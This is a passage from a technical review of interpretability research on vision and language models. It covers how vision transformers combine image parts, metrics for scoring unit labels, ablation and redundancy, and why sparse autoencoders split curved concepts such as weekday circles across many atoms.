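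Mannes and colleagues also found that the two encodings differ in how well they can be explained by labeling individual units. In networks with absolute encodings, about 20 of the 3,840 features in a sparse autoencoder held much of the information about position. Most of them covered a band of one or two rows or columns, which makes them easy to label. When the researchers shuffled these features' values among the patches without changing the image, ImageNet accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points, so the network uses them. They found no such features in rotary networks, where attention recomputes position in every block. After they switched off the rotations in the first six of 12 blocks, the later blocks restored 50–71% of the normal spatial structure. Explaining position in these networks requires describing an operation, and a list of active features is of little help.

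### From shared pieces to shared category

Blocking attention works only in networks that have attention. To compare all kinds of network, Doshi and colleagues measured how similar the activation vectors were for three kinds of picture pair, with 60 pairs of each:

- the same pieces but different animals, as in an anagram;
- different pieces and different animals;
- different pieces but the same animal.

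To measure the influence of shared pieces, take pairs showing different animals and subtract the average similarity of those with different pieces from that of those with shared pieces. To measure the influence of category, take pairs with different pieces and subtract the average similarity of different-animal pairs from that of same-animal pairs. For example, suppose the similarity is 0.7 for different animals with shared pieces, 0.4 for different animals with different pieces, and 0.5 for the same animal with different pieces. Sharing pieces then adds 0.3, while sharing a category adds only 0.1.

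In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar representations. Category began to matter just past the middle of the network, and by the last layers shared pieces had no effect. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered most in every layer. Across the networks, a higher Configural Shape Score went with more influence of category in the last layer (a correlation of 0.80) and less influence of shared pieces (−0.70).

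These correlations are less informative than they look. A network can't name both animals in a pair unless its last layers separate them, so high scorers were almost bound to show this pattern. The change in the middle of the network is more useful, and it occurs at about the depth where blocking distant patches did the most damage in DINOv2.

Doshi and colleagues think such networks owe their ability to training that rewards agreement between a part and the whole. DINOv2, for instance, learns by matching its output for a small crop of a picture to another network's output for a much larger view. They think filling in missing pixels, as masked autoencoders do, is too local a task to have this effect. That explanation fits poorly with Li and colleagues' finding that masked autoencoders were very good at spotting rearranged photographs. However, Doshi and colleagues' test involves naming an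 animal, which takes a classifier trained on labels, and Li and colleagues found that training on labels made networks less sensitive to arrangement.

### Keeping position while content changes

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* describes what happens to the patches along the way. It splits each patch's activation vector into three terms:

activation = average + position + content

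The first term is the average over all pictures and places. The position term is the average for one place over 5,000 pictures, minus the overall average. The content term is whatever remains, so it includes any interaction between what a patch shows and where it lies.

In DINOv2, the position terms preserved the image's layout through every layer. Plotted in three dimensions, they formed a nearly flat sheet with neighbouring patches side by side. In the supervised ViT-B/16, this sheet had collapsed almost to a line by the fifth layer. The content terms changed steadily from layer to layer in DINOv2, while in ViT-B/16 the early and late ones remained highly correlated. The paper interprets this as the supervised network mostly refining, for example, "eye" into a sharper "eye", while DINOv2 revises it into something like "eye in this face".

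This is a plausible account of how a network could build wholes, but the measurements show only that the content terms change. Those terms would also change if a network replaced local detail with something unrelated to the rest of the object. The paper compares only two networks, which differ in training data and patch size as well as training method.

*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) connects this account to the anagrams. It reports that networks with high Configural Shape Scores keep the spatial layout intact into deeper layers while long-range interactions enrich the content of the patches. It also reports that removing the influence of context in the middle blocks makes the score collapse, but it is a conference abstract and gives no figures for the collapse. The abstract makes the claim about position and content for high-scoring networks in general, but the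 full paper on that decomposition covers only one of these networks, DINOv2.

### A wider nose

Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) tested more directly whether one part of a face changes how a network represents another, in a short conference paper, *Leveraging Vision Transformers to Propose a Context-Dependent Computational Mechanism*. They used a vision transformer trained to recognise people. In photographs of nine people, they widened each nose in five steps, keeping every change within a single patch. For comparison, they added noise to the nose or scrambled its pixels, adjusting these versions so that the nose patch's first vector, before any attention, changed as much as it did for the wider nose.

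The wider nose made the network much less confident that the pictures showed the same person. By the third step, it classified nearly all the pictures as someone else. Noise and scrambling had far less effect.

The loss of confidence could have come straight from the nose patch or from its effect on the other patches. To separate the two, Saha and colleagues recorded the activations for an altered face and replayed them with the original nose vector put back at every stage. The class token then received the original nose, together with eyes and a mouth that the network had processed next to the wide one. They summarised confidence over the five steps as the area under a curve, where a larger area means that the network stayed surer of the original person:

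| Change to the nose | Altered face | Original nose vector put back |
|---|---|---|
| Wider | 1.60 | 1.81 |
| Noise | 3.44 | 3.47 |
| Scrambled pixels | 3.39 | 3.45 |

Putting the nose back recovered very little, so nearly all of the effect must have come through the other patches. The vectors for those patches had changed even though their pixels had not.

*Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers* (Saha, Konkle and Alvarez, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that this effect through the other patches changed the apparent identity in face-trained transformers but not in object-trained ones. The effect was much smaller when the faces were upside down. Similarly, the halves of composite faces interfere with each other much less when inverted. But the effect may also have shrunk because a network trained on upright faces recognises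 inverted ones so poorly that there is little identity left to shift. Ruling this out would require comparing upright and inverted faces that the network identifies equally well, and the abstract doesn't mention such a comparison.

Even for upright faces, the result doesn't show an interaction in the sense of γ. Attention might copy "wide nose" into the eye patch by adding a nose term to the patch's eye term. The eye patch would then depend on the nose, but widening the nose would add the same amount whatever the eyes looked like. A researcher could check this by repeating the four-face test with two pairs of eyes and two noses, recording from the eye patch. Exact additivity is unlikely, given how attention works, but the interaction could be small.

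### Labels learned from isolated parts

Any conclusion about unit labels is an inference, because these experiments did not test them. Suppose a researcher shows a network cut-out eyes, finds a middle-layer unit whose activation rises when the eyebrows are heavy, and labels it "heavy eyebrows". In a whole face, the same unit's activation at the same patch may also depend on the nose. The label could then be wrong for whole faces even though it was right for every isolated eye.

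A unit's label may still hold when context changes a patch's vector. Each block adds to the existing vector, so context could change some directions and leave the eyebrow direction alone. Context can even make a label more accurate, as it did for the mouth units in Hosoya and Hyvärinen's model, which responded to mouths rather than to any similar curve. Changes in a patch's entire vector don't show which units' labels have become unreliable, so it is safer for researchers to check a label on whole pictures, with the surroundings varied, before they rely on it.

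Two studies of CLIP come closer to testing this, both using features found by sparse autoencoders. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced which parts of a picture caused a feature to activate, rather than labelling the feature by the patches where it was strongest. One feature, which the researchers call "Despair", was strongest on a patch of bare floor but activated only when the picture contained both spilled pills and a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the floor would have mislabelled this feature, which is a single unit that tracks a combination. The researchers judged that about 14% of the first 100 features in layer 22 were strongest somewhere other than the patches that caused them to activate. Such features were scarce in layers before the ninth.

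Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, took two overlapping crops of the same picture, shifted by a single patch, and compared where each feature was active in the shared area. The pixels there were identical, so any difference had to come from the patches' new positions or the changed strip at the edge. Most features were active in the same places, but between 15% and 32% moved around, depending on the version of CLIP. These figures may understate how much features depend on context. A shift of one patch changes very little of the picture, and the measure compares only where a feature is active, so a feature that became half as strong everywhere would count as stable.

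The components that combine the parts may be easier to describe than the vectors they produce. Mannes and colleagues identified some attention heads that mainly restore the rows of a picture and others that mainly restore the columns. In one network, disabling the rotations in a single head lowered the accuracy of reading off a patch's row by 5.2 points, but its column by only 0.1. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise traced a transformer's preference for convex shapes in ambiguous pictures to particular heads, and showed that intervening on them could steer the outcome. A head produces a vector for every patch, so it is not a unit, and describing it means saying which patches it connects and what it passes between them.

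## Tests of explanations of single neurons and directions

Researchers usually label a unit by running a large collection of pictures through the network, looking at the few that activate the unit most, and naming what those pictures have in common. They then score the label by how well it fits the unit's activations. This method has the advantage of using whole pictures rather than isolated parts such as eyes. But a unit's top pictures are a tiny and unusual sample, and researchers who look only at them can easily miss an interaction between parts.

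### How a unit gets its label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this procedure for image networks. They assembled a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, such as cats, legs and crosswalks, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each channel, they found the activation level that it exceeded in only 0.5% of places across all the pictures, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with each concept:

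IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a channel marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 100 pixels, and they share 40, the score is 40/160, or 0.25. The channel's label is the concept with the highest score, as long as that score is above 0.04.

Two regions of equal size need to share only about 8% of their area to score 0.04. Freiesleben objects that nothing justifies such a low cut-off, and that even in ResNet, the best-performing network, only a small fraction of units passed it. The example units on Bau and colleagues' website score between about 0.09 and 0.29. The fixed activation level partly explains these low scores. If a concept covers 2% of the pixels and the channel marks only 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.25, however well the channel tracks the concept.

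Raters looked at the top 15 pictures for units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For interpretable units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels other people had written. Bau and colleagues also tested whether neurons are easier to label than arbitrary directions. When they rotated the layer's activation space at random, which preserves all its information, the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%.

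The concept list included whole objects, so a unit could get a label for one. But Bau and colleagues merged labels that differed only in position, so "left front cat leg" became "cat" and "leg". No label could specify how the parts had to be arranged.

Later methods mostly replaced the fixed list with free text. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a method by Bills and others for language models, in which a second language model predicts a neuron's activations from a written description of the neuron. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether a single visual feature explains all of a neuron's top pictures.

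### A unit that needs two parts

Suppose a unit fires at 1.0 when a picture shows eyes above a mouth, at 0.2 for eyes alone or a mouth alone, and at 0 for neither. If the effects of the two parts added up, the unit would fire at 0.4 for both, so the other 0.6 comes from their interaction. The pictures that activate the unit most all show eyes above a mouth, and someone could reasonably describe what they have in common as "eyes" or "mouth". A unit that fired at 0.5 for each part and 1.0 for both would have the same top pictures, even though it only adds the effects of the two parts.

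Suppose the collection has 1,000 pictures, of which 50 show both parts, 150 only eyes, 100 only a mouth, and 700 neither. The table shows scores for three labels for the unit with the interaction. The overlap score compares sets of pictures instead of areas, and the unit counts as active when its activation is above 0.5.

| Label | Share of top 50 pictures that fit | Overlap (IoU) | Correlation with activation |
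|---|---|---|---|
| "Eyes" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| "Mouth" | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| "Eyes above a mouth" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The top pictures don't distinguish the three labels, but the other two scores do. Correlation also distinguishes this unit from the one that only adds, for which "eyes" scores 0.79 and "eyes above a mouth" only 0.66. However, this works only if someone thinks of the third label and the collection includes both eyes without mouths and mouths without eyes. A researcher who tested only the label "eyes" might well be satisfied with its correlation of 0.67.

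### Which scores to trust

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels. Their motivating example is a neuron that fires for dogs and cats. "Animal" scores as well as "pet" on what they call recall, the share of the neuron's top pictures that fit the label. "Dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision, the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron.

They turned this into two sanity checks. One deletes half of a correct label's positive cases at random, which makes the label too narrow. The other adds about as many wrong positive cases as there are right ones, which makes it too broad. A useful score should drop in both checks. Only IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, and the area under the precision–recall curve dropped for more than 90% of units in every version of the checks. Recall never dropped when the label became too broad. Perhaps the most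 common test, showing people the pictures that most activate a unit and asking whether a label fits, measures only recall.

Labeling the eyes-above-mouth unit "eyes" is an error of this kind. Oikarinen and colleagues give the similar example of labeling a unit for flying birds "bird", which leaves out the context needed to activate the unit.

Most failures came from rare concepts. If a concept appears in one picture out of 1,000, a label that never applies is right 99.9% of the time, so accuracy is nearly useless. Correlation also fails if researchers calculate it on a sample that is half top pictures and half random ones, as some do to save money. Such a sample has too few ordinary pictures to show that a label is too broad.

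Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose meaning they already knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer, by checking whether correct labels scored higher than wrong ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, while recall got 0.67. They regard passing the sanity checks as necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. Even a good metric can only rank the labels that somebody has proposed.

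### Units that respond to what is missing

A unit may also depend on something that the pictures that activate it most don't show. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to a picture lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron from a positive connection to one detector and a negative connection to another. For example, a neuron that helps identify Border Collies might be activated by a Border Collie's snout and suppressed by features of a Leonberger, another breed.

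To measure how common this is, they took the 100 pictures that most activated each unit in a network's last layer before the classifier. They pasted a small patch into a corner of each picture and recorded the average activation:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch that activates the unit most | Patch that activates the unit least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
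| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, the suppressing patches removed most of the activation, even though what the unit normally responds to was usually still present. The effect in the transformer is harder to judge because every kind of patch lowered the activation somewhat.

Whether such a unit involves an interaction depends on its activation function. Before the ReLU, "snout minus Leonberger" is a sum with one negative weight. After the ReLU, the Leonberger features change the output only when there is a snout for them to cancel, which is an interaction. The label "Border Collie snout" is incomplete in both cases, so Hesse and colleagues suggest looking at the pictures that activate a unit least as well as those that activate it most.

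This omission can matter in practice. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch. A standard correction stopped the networks from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but they still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. When the malignant lesions had patches instead, the networks recognised only 17% of them. Also correcting for the missing patch raised this to 43%.

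### Neurons against learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find neurons or learned directions easier to understand. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or direction, nine that barely activated it, and two more. They chose which of the last two belonged with the strongly activating pictures, so guessing would be right half the time.

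The researchers tested 80 neurons in each of two networks and paired each neuron with a direction. To find the direction, they took the 300 pictures that most activated the neuron and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the layer's activations by adding together a few directions, in this case ten, in varying amounts. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest. They recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks.

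| | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In earlier studies, people could answer correctly without noticing what the unit responded to, for example if the strongly activating pictures all showed fish and the weakly activating ones all showed dogs. Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly activating pictures from similar categories where they could, though they think this only partly solved the problem. The directions became easier to interpret in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no reliable trend. The networks' decisions depended on the directions at least as much as on the neurons.

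These results are compatible with Bau and colleagues' rotation test. A random direction is usually worse than a neuron, but a well-chosen one can be better, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

The test measures only whether a unit's top pictures look alike. The eyes-above-mouth unit would score very well because all its top pictures are faces, but its score wouldn't show whether the parts interact. So the advantage of directions is evidence about which units to label, not about whether the labels capture how the parts combine.

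### Adding two neurons together

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for small combinations of neurons that are easier to interpret than the neurons themselves. They replaced human judges with an interpretability index, II, which is the average similarity between a unit's top five pictures according to another network. For two neurons a and b, they defined

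synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − the larger of II(a) and II(b)

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for horses and cars, and another has an activation of 1 for horses and cats. Each neuron's top pictures are a mixture, but the sum of the two activations is 2 for a horse and 1 for a car or a cat, so the top pictures for the sum are all horses. The neurons don't interact, since each adds the same amount whatever the other does. This has little to do with synergy in information theory, which concerns information that only the combination carries.

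In an early layer of a ResNet-50, most pairs had negative synergy, meaning that adding the neurons together reduced interpretability. A fair number had positive synergy, and neurons that were hard to interpret alone could gain the most from pairing. Klindt and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings from face-selective regions of monkeys' brains. The layer's 256 neurons form 32,640 pairs, so some of the best pairs may have scored well by chance, especially with only five pictures per unit.

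Feature synergy is evidence for using directions rather than single neurons as the units of explanation. The sum of two neurons is a direction, and a researcher can label it like any other unit. To support the stronger claim that groups of neurons carry meaning as groups, researchers would need to find something a group represents that no weighted sum of its neurons' activations can detect.

Klindt and colleagues also found that directions did better than neurons in untrained networks. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the pictures or the search for directions, rather than from what the network learned. Colin and colleagues used only trained networks, so their results can't rule this out.

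### Removing single units

None of these tests shows that the network uses what the label describes. To test this, researchers remove a unit, usually by setting its activation to zero, and see what changes.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in three image networks. They also scored how selective each unit was for one class:

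selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A unit's selectivity is (m − r)/(m + r), where m is its average activation for its favourite class and r is its average for all the others. An m of 6 and an r of 2 give 4/8, or 0.5. Selective units are the easiest to label, but they were no more important than others. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from removal was 0.095. In one trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Networks that had memorised random labels were more vulnerable to losing units than networks that had learned real patterns.

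Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found the same weak effects on overall accuracy but much larger ones on particular classes. In a scene classifier, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. The damaged classes closely matched the pictures that activated the units most strongly. Chance wouldn't explain that match, although with 365 classes it will sometimes produce a large drop in the worst-hit class. A unit's selectivity predicted this class-specific damage well.

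*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports how removing several units at once affects a network's ability to recognize ski resorts. With all 512 units in one layer, the network told ski resorts from other scenes 81.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the four most important units lowered accuracy to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Keeping only those 20 gave 77.7%. A small set of units was therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for this class, although the result doesn't show whether the 20 contributions add up or interact.

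Units can matter to a trained network even if it could have learned the task without them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. The networks didn't need selectivity to perform well, and in some cases did better without it. The most active units also aren't always the ones that produce the answer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that the most active features in the late layers of a vision transformer can work against the correct class.

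In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a network trained on face recognition. Some units responded strongly to one celebrity and others to several. The researchers removed each group separately, then both together, from every layer and trained a classifier to identify people from the remaining activations. Removing the single-celebrity units reduced the classifier's performance about as much as removing a random 10% of all units, while removing the several-celebrity units left it close to normal. Removing both groups reduced performance as much as removing a random 30%.

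Wang and colleagues conclude that the two groups can substitute for each other. They trained a new classifier on the remaining activations, so their results measure how much information about identity survived but don't show how the network's own answers changed. They also found that the combined activations of units with no preference for any identity didn't distinguish the celebrities. If identity were encoded as a pattern across units that mean nothing individually, those units should have carried some information about it, at least in a form the classifier could detect.

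### Redundancy or holism

It is tempting to conclude from a small effect that the unit means little alone and that only the whole pattern matters. But a unit can also have little effect because another unit does the same job. Suppose a network's score for the right answer depends on units A and B. The table shows how much the score might fall:

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
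| A and B add separate evidence | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Each is a backup for the other | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The network needs A and B together | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Only the last row describes a whole that depends on the combination of its parts, and there each removal does a lot of damage. The staircase network is an example, since removing either of its hidden units makes it give wrong answers. A small effect from removing one unit is therefore poor evidence for holism, because the unit could have a backup or be one of many that each add very little to a sum. Removing more units at once distinguishes these two cases. With a backup, the damage appears suddenly when the last copy is removed, while in a sum it grows steadily.

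*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) gives a clear example of backups. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, removing unit 12 or unit 19 alone had little effect on recognising sixes, but removing both made the network misclassify a large share of them. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) provides some evidence for the prediction about wholes. In small networks trained on logic tasks, removing neurons that carried much of their information jointly with others did the most harm, especially for XOR. Training with randomly disabled units, which encourages backups, made the networks more robust in general, but XOR networks remained fragile.

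Researchers need to measure the network's score before the network turns it into a final choice. Suppose units A and B each add 1 to the score, and the network answers "face" whenever the score is above 0.5. Removing either unit leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it. Judged by the answer alone, A and B look like perfect backups for each other, even though each always adds the same amount to the score.

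The word "redundancy" can also mislead. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses it for a model of gene activity in which removing two related features together did less damage than the sum of the separate removals. In the table above, that pattern indicates units that the network needs together, not backups. It would also occur if one feature simply passed its signal on to the other. Joint removal alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have to trace the connections.

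A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and far more larger groups, so nobody can test them all. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a class. Removing ten units chosen this way lowered accuracy on the class by over 40 points on average, while removing random sets made almost no difference. But this kind of search can miss two units that back each other up perfectly, since removing either one alone has no effect.

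Removing a direction rather than a single unit can remove many copies of the same information at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model in which one unit distinguished function words such as "the" from content words. Removing that unit barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. This method works only when the copies share a direction and the researcher has found it. If the network represents something along a curve, removing one direction may leave much of it in place.

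## Sparse autoencoders and curved representations

Language models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, along curves. These curves are hard to capture with sparse autoencoders, a standard source of units to label, because each atom is a single straight direction.

### The equations

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write a sparse autoencoder as two steps and a loss. For an activation vector x,

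z = ReLU(xW)

reconstruction = zD

loss = ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

The encoder multiplies x by a weight matrix W to get one number per atom, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Most encoders also subtract a threshold from each number before the ReLU. The resulting code, z, lists how strongly each atom is active. Each row of D is an atom, a direction of length 1, and the reconstruction, zD, is the sum of the atoms multiplied by their strengths. The first part of the loss is the squared distance between x and zD. R(z) measures how much of the dictionary the code uses, often as the sum of its entries (the L1 penalty), and λ sets the weight of this term. TopK designs instead keep only the k largest entries of z.

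This design builds in the linear representation hypothesis, with the further condition that a concept's strength can't be negative.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. The table gives each day's projection onto the direction toward Monday and onto a perpendicular direction.

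| Day | Angle | Monday direction | Direction at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The Monday direction gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, so it doesn't distinguish them. The other direction gives each day a different value, but from highest to lowest the days are Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday. Monday is in the middle, so no single cut-off separates it from the other days, and moving forward a day sometimes raises the value and sometimes lowers it. The two coordinates together identify every day and keep the days in order.

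A sparse autoencoder can't use these two coordinates directly, because many of them are negative and its code can't be. Two atoms can reach only the points in the wedge between them. Reaching the whole circle takes at least three atoms, which could be 120 degrees apart. Four atoms can do the job of two signed coordinates, with one atom for each sign of each coordinate. Seven atoms can mark one day each, provided that a threshold keeps the Monday atom silent on Tuesdays and Sundays. All three arrangements can reconstruct the days exactly, but the penalty treats them differently:

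| Atoms | Most atoms active for any day | Average sum of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 2 | 1.64 |
| Four | 2 | 1.27 |
| Seven | 1 | 1.00 |

The L1 penalty therefore favours seven atoms, even though the circle has only two dimensions.

### Circles in real language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles like this in real models. They grouped atoms that pointed in similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. They found circles for the days of the week and for the months in both GPT-2, a small, early language model, and the larger Mistral 7B. In GPT-2 they also found a circle for the years of the 20th century.

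A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, since a model could store them as two separate quantities. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on approximate scores for irreducibility.

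To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the point on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried other positions in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, so a model can contain a circle without being able to calculate with it.

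A plane found from a group of atoms worked nearly as well in these interventions as one fitted directly to the activations. It worked far better when used two layers earlier than the layer it came from. So together the atoms preserved something that Mistral uses, though none could represent the circle alone.

Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method missed them.

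### Why a circle can take dozens of atoms

In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, so the days aren't completely separate points. A continuous circle has no obvious number of atoms for an autoencoder to use. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from all around a circle. As they added atoms, each one covered a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly. This could continue for dozens of atoms before the improvement stopped.

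Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a lower bound on how many atoms a feature needs. Suppose a feature varies freely in d dimensions, at a distance t from the origin, and the code can use only k atoms at once, where k is less than d. To keep the error below ε, the number of atoms must grow at least in proportion to

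(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For a circle with one active atom, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many atoms. If the code can use d atoms at once, with negative strengths allowed, d atoms are enough. But Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that the L1 penalty rewards extra atoms even then. The table of three, four and seven atoms illustrates why. Their result about the L1 penalty doesn't cover TopK autoencoders.

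Michaud and colleagues worry that common curved concepts could use up atoms that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features because a single curved feature took up most of the remaining atoms. However, when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped dividing up the shape. A likely reason is that a threshold can no longer separate one day from the next. Tuesday at distance 2 has a projection of 1.25 onto the Monday atom, which is more than Monday itself has at distance 1. Engels and colleagues found circles that do vary in radius, and they describe the overall shape as a cone. It remains open whether large autoencoders waste many atoms in this way.

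### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues propose a model of representations in which each concept has its own manifold:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + f₃(m₃) + …

Here m₁ is a position on the first manifold, such as a day on the circle, and f₁ maps it into activation space. Only a few concepts are present at once. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this becomes the linear representation hypothesis.

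Under one definition, an autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed set of atoms reconstructs every point on it to within some error ε. If the manifold lies in a k-dimensional space, the set may contain at most k atoms.

Their recovery theorem gives conditions under which an idealised decoder captures the manifold with an error proportional to the reconstruction error. This decoder searches the dictionary for the best atoms instead of relying on a trained encoder. The dictionary must contain k atoms that span the manifold's space, and the reconstruction error must be low. The atoms must also be incoherent, meaning that no two are so closely aligned that the absolute value of their dot product reaches 1/(2k − 1).

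For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so any two atoms must lie at least 70.5 degrees apart, with opposite directions counted as the same. The seven day atoms break this rule, since neighbouring ones have a dot product of 0.62. At most two atoms in the circle's plane can satisfy it, and they can cover a circle centred on the origin only if their strengths can be negative. The theorem's idealised decoder allows negative strengths but a ReLU doesn't, so a standard autoencoder can't use this solution for even the simplest curved concept unless something shifts the circle away from the origin.

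Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes, which for the days would look like this:

- **Compact capture.** The same few atoms are active for every day, and their strengths determine which day it is.
- **Shattering.** Each day has its own atom, and no two of these atoms are active together.
- **Dilution.** Many atoms cover overlapping stretches of the week, perhaps one for Monday and Tuesday and another for Tuesday to Thursday. Several are active each day, and no small set of them is enough.

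The test used artificial data made from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. Each data point was the sum of points on four of the 48 shapes, in a 128-dimensional space. The TopK autoencoders had 512 atoms and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once. They captured the shapes best with about four active atoms. The shapes shattered when fewer were active and were diluted when many more were.

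The peak at four is a little odd. Most of the shapes need two to four dimensions, so a full set of coordinates for four shapes takes about ten atoms. An autoencoder limited to four atoms can't use a full set for every shape, so the best result in this test still falls short of the ideal in the definition.

Bhalla and colleagues studied nine concepts, including colour, temperature, age, days and years, in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. Moving an activation along a concept's curve, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's next-word probabilities smoothly. The researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. On average, reconstructing a concept took far more atoms than it had dimensions, which they interpret as dilution.

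Dalili and Mahdavi report something similar for months in Mistral 7B. They selected 77 atoms that responded to month names, and the 12 that contributed most to representing the months made up only 28% of the total activation.

The labels can still be useful despite dilution. Bhalla and colleagues found that, on the curve for years, some atoms tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others tracked the decade. If the active labels are "ends in 7" and "1980s", a reader can work out that the year is 1987. But the labels don't show that 1987 lies next to 1988, or that the years form a curve.

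### Grouping atoms by when they are active

If no single atom shows the curve, a researcher could look for groups of atoms that do. Bhalla and colleagues find these groups with an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. For each input, an atom has a value s of +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive atoms is proportional to

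exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. After allowing for all the other atoms, Jᵢⱼ is positive if atoms i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Two atoms that serve as coordinates for the same circle should have a positive J, while a Monday atom and a Tuesday atom should have a strongly negative one. Both patterns suggest that the atoms belong together, so the method groups atoms whose J is large in absolute value.

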